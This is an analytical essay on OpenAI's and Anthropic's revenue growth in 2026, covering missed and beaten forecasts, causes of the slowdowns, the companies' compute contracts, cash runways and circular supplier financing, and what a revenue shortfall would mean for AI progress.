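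You and Bye add OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues together because some of Anthropic's growth came at OpenAI's expense. Suppose customers spend $30 billion with OpenAI and $10 billion with Anthropic, and half of OpenAI's business then moves to Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue rises 2.5-fold, to $25 billion, but the combined figure stays at $40 billion because customers are spending no more on AI than before.

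The correction does not cover business that moves to or from Google, and different accounting methods can distort it. For example, if a customer moves $100 of spending from OpenAI models through Microsoft to Claude through Amazon, OpenAI loses perhaps $20 of revenue and Anthropic gains $100. Combined revenue would then rise by $80, although the customer pays the same amount.

### Forecasts and what happened

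Most of the forecasts made before the summer of 2026 were too low. Those made since then look too high, at least for OpenAI.

| Forecast | Source and date | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's run rate, end of 2025 | Epoch AI, October 2025 | over $20 billion | $21.4 billion |
| OpenAI's 2026 revenue | OpenAI, autumn 2025 | about $30 billion | about $35 billion (estimate) |
| Anthropic overtakes OpenAI | Epoch AI, early 2026 | mid-2026 | about April 2026 |
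| Anthropic's second-quarter revenue | Anthropic, 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion |
| Anthropic's run rate, end of July 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 | over $50 billion | above $65 billion |
| OpenAI's first-quarter revenue | OpenAI's internal target | undisclosed | $5.7 billion, a miss |
| OpenAI's run rate, end of 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 | $70 billion or more | about $50 billion at the end of November |

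Early in 2026 Epoch AI projected that Anthropic's run rate would pass OpenAI's by the middle of the year if both companies' growth trends continued. Since reaching $1 billion, Anthropic's run rate had grown 10× a year and OpenAI's 3.4×. Epoch AI called extending these trends an aggressive way to forecast. Growth that fast often slows, both companies reportedly expected to grow more slowly in 2026, and Anthropic's growth since July 2025 had been closer to 7× a year. At 7×, starting from the run rates at the end of 2025, Anthropic would not have passed OpenAI until early 2027.

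Anthropic passed OpenAI in about April, when its run rate was above $30 billion and OpenAI's was around $25 billion. Recognised revenue fits that timing, since OpenAI's was higher in the first quarter, at $5.7 billion to Anthropic's $4.7 billion, and far lower in the second. The aggressive forecast had predicted that Anthropic would pass OpenAI a few months later than it did, and adjusting the forecast for the apparent slowdown would have made it much less accurate.

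Anthropic's own forecasts were also too low. The Next Web reported that the company had told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue for the second quarter and a run rate of over $50 billion by the end of July. Revenue was 6% higher than forecast, and the run rate was about 30% higher.

OpenAI missed its revenue target for the first quarter of 2026, and had already failed to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*. The article attributes this to Google's Gemini chatbot, Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses, and a worrying number of cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI should still beat its $30 billion revenue target for the whole year by about 16% because of a strong third quarter.

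These errors partly reflect who set each figure and why. A company about to sell shares has good reason to give investors a forecast it can beat, while managers often set internal targets high to motivate staff. Outsiders also learn about internal targets mostly through leaks, and missed targets are more newsworthy than those that are met.

OpenAI's latest miss is the largest in dollars. Its run rate was just under $50 billion at the end of September, and it expected growth of about 40% in the fourth quarter. At a steady growth rate, it would have reached about $62.5 billion by the end of November. The actual figure was $50 billion, 20% lower, which matches the shortfall the Wall Street Journal reported.

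The miss looks less serious next to OpenAI's older plans. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expected in 2025 that its revenue would grow 2.3× in 2026, 2× in 2027 and 1.6× in 2028, which would bring in about $60 billion in 2027. To reach that from $50 billion a year, it needs to grow only 1.4× during 2027. OpenAI has since raised its 2027 forecast to $105 billion, which is hard to believe given the autumn's figures.

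### Anthropic's slow third quarter

Nolan reports that Anthropic's recognised revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. The quarterly increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, whereas steady percentage growth would have made it rise. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, calculated monthly sales from the early results and concluded that they had barely grown from July to September.

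Growth in run rates has slowed even more sharply. Axios noted that Anthropic's run rate rose sevenfold from December to the end of July. That pace would multiply sales by about 30 in a full year. Over the next three months the run rate rose 25%, a pace that would multiply sales by 2.4 in a year.

Customers' payments also suggest a slowdown. Ramp, which handles business spending, publishes an index of what more than 85,000 US businesses pay for AI. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the heaviest 1% of users peaked in July. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written digest of a TechCrunch report, says that spending growth fell from 42% in July to 1.5% across August and September. Customers kept using more tokens, but OpenAI and Anthropic had cut some prices by about half. The digest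 is a weak source for exact numbers, and Ramp's customers may not be typical.

Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth will slow, perhaps sharply. This warning is weaker evidence, because companies that sell shares list such risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, and any company growing ninefold a year must slow down eventually.

Several things could explain the slow quarter:

- **Price cuts.** Anthropic says that lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million. Adding that back raises the quarter's growth only from 47% to 52%.
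- **Season.** The seasonal dip that Mowshowitz mentions did not appear a year earlier, when Anthropic's revenue grew faster in the third quarter than in the fourth.
- **Shortage of compute.** Anthropic had to buy expensive short-term capacity. But its compute bill rose by nearly 80% from the second quarter to the third, much faster than revenue, and a company that cannot serve all its customers has little reason to cut prices.
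- **Model quality.** Besides the unpopular Opus versions and OpenAI's better models, Mowshowitz mentions problems over data retention with Anthropic's Fable model.
- **Lost or refused business.** Huxiu's *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft, two large customers, had begun to use more of their own AI tools. Anthropic also turned away some revenue linked to distillation, in which another developer trains its model on Claude's answers.

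Model quality is the explanation that best fits the timing. OpenAI's run rate, after subtracting its partners' share, rose by about two-thirds between the end of July and the end of September, while Anthropic's rose by less than a tenth. Some customers must have switched, though these totals do not show how many.

Anthropic's growth in October is evidence against a lasting slowdown. Its run rate rose 14% that month, after the release of Opus 5.5, a pace that would multiply sales by 4.8 in a year. According to Huxiu, investors told Reuters that Anthropic still expected to end the year at a run rate of $110 billion. Two more months of 14% growth would bring it to about $105 billion, so the target is ambitious but within reach. If Anthropic hits it, the run rate will have grown at 3.5× a year since July, well below the pace of early 2026.

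### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI had the opposite sequence, with strong growth in the third quarter and then a stall. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, but both figures are rounded, so it could have grown by a few per cent in between.

The data company TickerTrends (2026) estimates OpenAI's run rate independently. Its figures are higher than OpenAI's own but follow the same pattern. They rose 13.4% in the four weeks to 24 September, as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but only 1.9% from 2 October to 25 November.

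The estimate of OpenAI's run rate jumped by 9% between 24 September and 2 October, so its growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. The run rate was growing at about 1.9× a year measured from the earlier date, but only about 1.14× measured from the later one. A stall of eight weeks is informative, but it is too short to give a reliable yearly rate.

Insiders mainly blame GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November. Yuan Xinyue (袁心玥, 2026), in *OpenAI被困在增长里*, reports that well-known early testers disliked it and that one of them found it almost unusable for complex tasks. By one measure, GPT-6.2 had 5.9% of spending on metered access soon after its release, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. But GPT-6.2 cannot explain why growth had already stopped in October, when it was not yet on sale and customers were using GPT-6, which they liked.

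According to Forlini, OpenAI responded to the reports by pointing to its business sales, whose run rate doubled in the third quarter. That growth came before the stall. OpenAI also said advertising was growing rapidly. Yuan puts the advertising run rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion, but the higher figure is only about 6% of the total.

### The two companies together

Anthropic struggled in the summer and OpenAI in the autumn, so each company's figures on their own exaggerate the swings in demand for AI. The next table combines their recognised revenue. The fourth-quarter estimate assumes that OpenAI's revenue stays at $50 billion a year. For Anthropic, the low figure assumes no growth after October, and the high figure assumes a run rate that reaches $110 billion in December.

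| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Growth on the quarter before | The same growth for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | $10.4 billion | – | – |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $18.3 billion | 75% | 9.4× |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $27.0 billion | 48% | 4.8× |
| Fourth (estimate) | $12.5 billion | $20–24 billion | $33–36 billion | 21–35% | 2.2–3.3× |

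AI revenue growth is therefore slowing, even after allowing for customers who switch. In August, You and Bye saw early signs of this. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, from $30 billion to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. They warned that the dates and amounts were too uncertain to take literally.

Yearly totals will not show the slowdown for some time. The two companies recorded about $4.1 billion of revenue in 2024 and 4.3 times as much, $17.7 billion, in 2025. They should record $88–92 billion in 2026, about five times the 2025 figure, so annual accounts alone would suggest that growth had sped up.

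Even the low estimate of growth for the fourth quarter, 2.2× a year, is more than either company needs to pay for its present plans. But it is less than tripling, and the growth rate is trending down.

### Wider adoption or better models?

How far to extrapolate these growth rates depends on what drives them. You and Bye distinguish diffusion, in which more people and companies adopt existing AI, from progress, in which better models do things customers could not buy before. Growth from diffusion fades within a few years, but growth from progress can last as long as the models keep improving.

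In a simple model of adoption, growth slows quickly as a product spreads. Suppose 10% of the eventual customers have bought a product, and the ratio of buyers to non-buyers triples every year. The share who have bought rises to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% over the next four years. Revenue grows 2.5× in the first year, then 2×, 1.5× and 1.2×, although nothing about the product or its competitors has changed.

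New capabilities can restart this process, as ChatGPT did in 2023 and better coding agents did around the end of 2025. OpenAI took in only $28 million in 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT, and reached a run rate of $1 billion the next year. You and Bye describe growth curves in general as "a series of stacked S-curves". They don't reject either camp's view outright, and leave open whether each advance will bring in new customers or whether frontier AI as a whole will saturate.

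People who expect fast growth to continue can point out that, for more than two years, anyone who predicted that growth would soon fall to normal rates was wrong, including the companies themselves. But growth has slowed for two quarters, and no company with this much revenue has ever doubled it in a year.

The argument from progress also has a gap, because steady improvement in the models is enough to keep revenue rising but not to keep it tripling. Revenue triples only if each year's new uses bring in twice as much as all existing uses combined. From a base of $130 billion, new uses would have to add $260 billion in the first year and $780 billion in the second. A jump of that proportion has happened once, when coding added about $100 billion to a base of $30 billion. Whether automating other office work would bring another depends on how much better the models get at that work and how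 much of the gain developers can keep despite competition.

Epoch AI's 2025 study gives a rough idea of how far adoption could raise revenue without better models. Epoch AI assumed that the AI products of the time and their near successors could raise productivity by 10% in all work that people can do remotely, which it took to be about a fifth of a $110 trillion world economy. If developers collected a tenth of that gain, they would take in about $220 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic already have well over half as much, so on these numbers adoption alone would not double their revenue again. Epoch AI called its inputs speculative, and the true ceiling for today's products is probably higher because current models can do more than those of 2025.

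### Data that would tell them apart

One way to tell whether adoption or better models drive revenue growth is to check if revenue rises between model releases or mainly just after them. OpenAI's revenue grew in a burst around the launch of GPT-6 and then stopped growing, which suggests that growth depends on better models. If adoption were driving it, revenue should have kept rising in October as more companies took up GPT-6. But the burst could also have come from customers switching from Anthropic, and later price cuts could have hidden further growth in use. A fair test would track total spending across all developers and record tokens and prices separately.

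Customer numbers seem to support adoption instead. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 grew about 12.5-fold in the year to September 2026, according to figures Ehsan reports, and quarterly revenue grew 12.3-fold. Revenue per large customer therefore hardly changed, and nearly all the growth came from having more of them. But many of these customers probably came, or increased their spending past $100,000, because Claude had become much better at programming, so customer counts can't separate the effect of adoption from that of Claude's improvement.

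Data on how much each year's new customers spend in later years would help explain revenue growth. If companies that became customers in 2024 spend much more after each new model and little more in between, AI progress is driving growth. If their spending levels off while new customers supply all the increase, growth will fade once most of the likely buyers have signed up. Revenue by occupation would also be useful, because programmers took up AI first. Fast growth in law or accounting after spending on coding levels off would be good evidence that new capabilities open new markets.

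Such data would also need a measure of progress that reflects what customers value, because models can improve on tests without bringing in more revenue. Yuan reports that on the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model very smart but admitted that the company had a lot of work to do to make its models easier to use and work with.

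## What happens if revenue falls behind the compute already ordered?

AI revenue growth slowed in the second half of 2026, and most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered has not yet arrived. Anthropic has enough cash to keep paying for its contracts until about late 2029 even if its sales fall by half. OpenAI could absorb a much smaller revenue shortfall because it already spends far more than it takes in.

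### Amodei's bankruptcy argument

In February 2026 Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic had not ordered far more compute, although he expected AI to match a "country of geniuses" within a year or two. He set out the reasoning to the podcaster Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*:

1. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annualised $10 billion or so at the start of 2026.
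2. Building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so the company had to decide then how much compute it would have in late 2027.
3. If tenfold growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by late 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year to match, or $5 trillion over five years.
4. If revenue came to $800 billion instead, the company would go bankrupt, and no hedge could prevent it.

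The same order would ruin Anthropic if growth came a year late, because the company would have $100 billion of revenue and a $1 trillion bill. If revenue grew 5× a year instead of 10×, it would have $250 billion. Amodei was fairly confident about the technology but not about when it would bring in revenue. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after the "country of geniuses", and that he could even imagine it taking five.

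The $800 billion example is extreme because the developer commits all of its expected revenue to compute. Even with revenue of $1 trillion, it would lose money after paying its staff. If it ordered only $500 billion of compute, revenue of $800 billion would leave $300 billion for everything else. But it still couldn't afford the smaller order if growth came a year late or was only 5×, so the warning about timing is more convincing than the warning about a 20% miss.

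Amodei responded by ordering hundreds of billions of dollars of compute rather than trillions, and accepting that Anthropic might have to turn customers away. Sales in 2026 stayed close to the tenfold growth he had declined to bet on, and Anthropic had to buy expensive short-term compute in the third quarter.

### Ordering too much or too little

Suppose a developer has sales of $10 billion a year and must order next year's compute now. Each dollar of compute supports up to $2 of sales, and other costs equal 25% of sales. The table shows next year's profit, in billions of dollars, for three sizes of order.

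| Order sized for | Compute bill | Demand grows 2× | Demand grows 3× | Demand grows 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× growth | 10 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| 3× growth | 15 | 0 | +7.5 | +7.5 |
| 5× growth | 25 | −10 | −2.5 | +12.5 |

A developer that orders enough compute for 5× revenue growth but grows only 2× loses $10 billion, or half its sales for the year. If it orders for 2× when it could have grown 5×, it still makes money but misses out on $7.5 billion of profit. If the three growth rates are equally likely, the two smaller orders each produce an average profit of $5 billion, and the largest breaks even on average.

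Compute contracts usually last for years, so the outcome also depends on demand after the first year. If demand doubles again in the second year, the developer with the oversized order makes a profit of $5 billion and needs only enough cash to cover the first year's loss. If demand stops growing after the first year, it loses $10 billion a year for as long as the contract runs, or $50 billion over five years.

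The table understates the harm from ordering too little. EconoTimes reports that Amodei said a shortage could send customers to competitors, and some may not come back. A developer can limit this by buying extra compute at short notice. In the example, serving another $10 billion of demand earns $2.5 billion at the long-term price of compute, $1.25 billion if short-term compute costs 25% more, and nothing if it costs 50% more.

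Better margins make large orders safer. If each dollar of compute supported $3 of sales, the order for 3× growth would earn $10 billion on average, against $8.3 billion for either of the other two. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's margins gave it this kind of buffer, and that its business customers were less fickle than consumers.

### Which contracts Anthropic could leave

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts require it to spend a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in a draft prospectus that Dina quotes. If Anthropic used only $100 billion of computing under its $121.3 billion Google contract, it would owe up to $21.3 billion more, subject to adjustments and exceptions.

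*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the terms of the main contracts. The totals for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are more recent and come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Arrangement | Amount | What happens if Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft clouds | $276.2 billion | It still owes the minimums, and can leave only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract |
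| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, starting in early 2027 |
| Google-designed chips for 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Payments vary with delivery, price and how Anthropic deploys the chips |
| Rent on Broadcom's chips | up to $42 billion of rent | It can postpone payment by issuing interest-bearing notes |

Anthropic could cut its compute commitments most quickly by ending its two SpaceX contracts. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill in the third quarter. Anthropic could end both by the end of May 2027 if it gives notice as soon as it can. SpaceX can also end them, so Anthropic might lose the capacity while it still needs it.

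*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion Anthropic had committed by early November depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet or comes with a right to terminate. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion by September 2027. The conditions often concern the supplier's finances. For example, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its site. A credit squeeze could therefore cancel some of Anthropic's bills, but it would also take away capacity that customers might want.

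Sean points out that Anthropic pays the three cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, so it pays later if they deliver late. Under Anthropic Direct, the company secures buildings and power early but waits to order the chips until it knows more about demand.

Reselling spare capacity would be less dependable. SpaceX has rented out chips to a competing developer, but it did so while compute was scarce. If demand for AI fell across the industry, many companies would have spare chips to rent out at once, and rental prices would drop.

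Anthropic is also trying to match its fixed bills with guaranteed income. Kahn reports that it offers business customers cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending that they can't cancel. In June it had $10.8 billion of contracted sales, only about 15% of the $70.7 billion in bills due in the year to September 2027.

### How long the cash would last

The share sale in November gave Anthropic much more cash to fall back on than the $81 billion of the base offering. The company received $91.6 billion from the public sale after the banks that handled it used an option to buy more shares (Anthropic, 2026). It raised a further $26.0 billion by selling shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), it expected to keep about $117 billion after fees.

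Adding the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted in October brings Anthropic's savings to about $248 billion. If 55% of revenue goes to compute, revenue then has to grow about 3.5% a year for Anthropic to meet every payment through 2030, down from 11% with savings of $212 billion.

The next table shows what would happen if sales stopped growing or fell. It assumes that other cash costs stay at the third quarter's pace of about $18 billion a year, that Anthropic cancels nothing, and that payments after September 2027 are spread evenly to the end of 2030.

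| Yearly sales from October 2026 | Left for compute each year | Shortfall in the first 12 months | Savings last until |
|---|---|---|---|
| $81 billion (October's pace) | $63 billion | $8 billion | after 2030, with about $60 billion left |
| $61 billion (a quarter lower) | $43 billion | $28 billion | autumn 2030 |
| $40 billion (half) | $22 billion | $49 billion | late 2029 |

Leaving the SpaceX contracts or cutting staff would make the money last longer. But the table includes no spending on new compute, and a developer whose sales had halved would probably need better models to win customers back. Anthropic could survive for years on these figures, but it might not stay competitive.

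The loans that Anthropic's partners have offered would be less useful in a crisis. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which fell to $10 billion when it bought shares in November. Google can postpone funding tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Amazon offers another $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, so that money would arrive only if the buildout continued.

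A revenue shortfall would strain OpenAI's finances much sooner. Its forecasts for 2027 imply about $145 billion of cash spending and $105 billion of revenue. If revenue only doubled from 2026, to $70 billion, and spending went ahead as planned, OpenAI would burn $75 billion instead of $40 billion. It ended 2025 with roughly $25 billion of cash, raised $122 billion in March and expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. If it has received all the money investors promised, it will start 2027 with about $100 billion, so one such year would use up three-quarters of its cash. It would then have to raise money after a bad year or cut back its plans.

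### Who would bear the losses

Shareholders would lose first, because suppliers and lenders have a legal claim to be paid before them and share prices fall as soon as investors expect trouble. In April 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its targets for revenue and users, shares in its investor SoftBank fell nearly 12%, those in CoreWeave 7.1% and those in Oracle 6.5%, according to City AM's *The AI bubble has a name*. The report did not say that OpenAI had missed a payment to any of them.

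Some cloud companies could lose more on their investments in AI developers than on unpaid compute bills. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Amazon's notes entitle it to 1.84 billion Anthropic shares, worth $152.8 billion at the offering price of $83. That exceeds the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with Amazon by 2036. If Anthropic's share price halved, Amazon's claim would lose about $76 billion, even if Anthropic paid every bill on time.

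Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses and could rent the chips to someone else. Amazon can also recover $6.2 billion of older loans by withholding money it owes Anthropic under their other agreements. SpaceX looks more exposed. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic.

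Companies that build data centres with borrowed money have less to fall back on. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub explains that the assets behind those leases are on other companies' balance sheets, and that Anthropic's promise to pay rent allows the owners to borrow.

The owners of a $10 billion data centre might put in $2 billion and borrow the other $8 billion. If the developer stopped paying and the only new tenant offered much lower rent, the site might be worth only $6 billion. The owners would lose their $2 billion and the lender would lose another $2 billion. Several lenders often share a loan of this size, so each would bear only part of the loss. According to Augment, arrangers were dividing up a chip lease for Anthropic worth about $36 billion in this way in June 2026.

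Lenders can also pull back before any developer defaults. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies whose only substantial revenue came from AI data centres, and he predicted that many small cloud providers would fail. Musk sells compute himself, so he benefits if customers doubt his smaller rivals. But Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that its suppliers may deliver capacity late, charge more for it, or never deliver it if they can't get financing.

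If OpenAI's revenue does not catch up with its plans, the most likely outcome, according to City AM, is that Microsoft, Amazon or Google absorbs the company. OpenAI's investors could then lose heavily while its models kept running in the same data centres.

### When suppliers fund their own customer

Suppose a chip supplier invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it on the supplier's chips. The supplier reports $10 billion in sales. Other investors may see those sales as evidence of demand and pay for more chip production, even though AI users have not yet paid anything.

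Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is a documented case. It leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary, which owes rent every quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes how Anthropic can pay:

1. Anthropic gives Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later, in place of cash. It can do this for up to $42 billion of rent.
2. Broadcom hands over no cash for the note. It simply accepts the debt as payment.
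3. The debt grows by 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues the note during what the contract calls a breach period. The interest is added to the debt each quarter.

At 9% interest, $1 billion of rent becomes a debt of $1.56 billion after five years. Anthropic would eventually have to repay it from sales or new investors' money. Zinner reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares on 20 November. Because the lease, the loan and the share purchase all reflect Broadcom's opinion, they are not three independent signs of confidence in Anthropic.

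Such deals also concentrate losses if demand is lower than expected. Broadcom could lose rent and the value of its notes and shares at the same time.

Suppliers have long helped customers to buy their products, and defenders of the AI deals regard them as ordinary vendor financing. Anthropic also receives fairly little from suppliers compared with its other funding and its revenue. The seven companies that bought shares privately in November supplied 22% of what Anthropic raised that month, and their $26.0 billion is less than the $33.2 billion of revenue Anthropic recorded in the first nine months of the year. Circular financing makes demand for Anthropic's models look somewhat firmer than it is, but it cannot account for most of that demand.

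### What a shortfall would do to AI progress

A revenue shortfall might speed up research at first. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of a developer that pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If customers spend only $90 billion, serving them takes $30 billion of compute, which leaves $70 billion for research instead of $50 billion, but the developer loses $10 billion. Amodei thinks the extra research compute would bring only a modest gain, because returns diminish at that scale.

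If weak sales in 2027 led the developer to order less compute, its compute growth would slow mainly in 2028 and 2029, because orders take one to two years to arrive.

Amodei estimates that the industry is building 10–15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and that the amount roughly triples each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year for each gigawatt, the 2029 capacity would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. He finds it hard to imagine that AI revenue won't be in the trillions before 2030. But if revenue is still in the hundreds of billions, nobody will be able to pay for that much compute, and its growth must slow.

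How far compute growth slows depends on how useful AI becomes. Suppose models stop improving much and a leading developer's sales settle at $200 billion a year. If it spends half of that on compute, it can afford about 7–10 gigawatts of capacity, and that figure would stay flat from year to year. Its computing power would then grow only as chips improved. At 40% a year, a tenfold increase would take nearly seven years, compared with about two years when compute triples annually. The developer could stretch its money somewhat by putting new chips into existing buildings. But growth would return to today's pace only if AI could do a substantial part of the work that people are now paid to do.

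A developer probably could not escape the slowdown by ordering more compute and waiting for revenue to follow. Compute and revenue have grown together in recent years, but probably in large part because higher sales let developers afford more compute. Revenue is unlikely to rise exactly in step with compute, since even large increases in compute improve a model's accuracy only modestly. In well-known experiments on scaling, researchers had to double training compute about 20 times, a million-fold increase, to halve a model's prediction error. Small gains in accuracy can still open large markets, as they did for coding agents, but a developer can't count on that happening each time it triples its order.

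### Could better algorithms make up for less compute?

The main reply is that AI progress also comes from better algorithms, and that AI can increasingly do the research. Amodei expects algorithms to keep improving even after spending on training levels off. According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote in early November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On 10 November the company said it had met the definition, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed from current ones.

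Ryan Greenblatt's equation linking software progress to research labour and research compute gives a rough idea of how much AI would have to help to offset slower growth in compute. If a developer's research compute grows 1.5× a year for two years instead of 3×, it ends up with a quarter of the research compute it would otherwise have had, and with the same number of researchers, its software progresses 46% more slowly. To make up the difference, AI would have to do enough research to multiply the developer's effective labour by about three.

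That may be possible, since AI already writes much of the developers' code. But AI researchers need compute too, so a developer short of it would have to divide what it has between running them and testing their ideas. The equation also treats labour and compute as partly interchangeable at any scale. If some ideas can be tested only in very large training runs, adding more AI researchers would not replace the missing compute.
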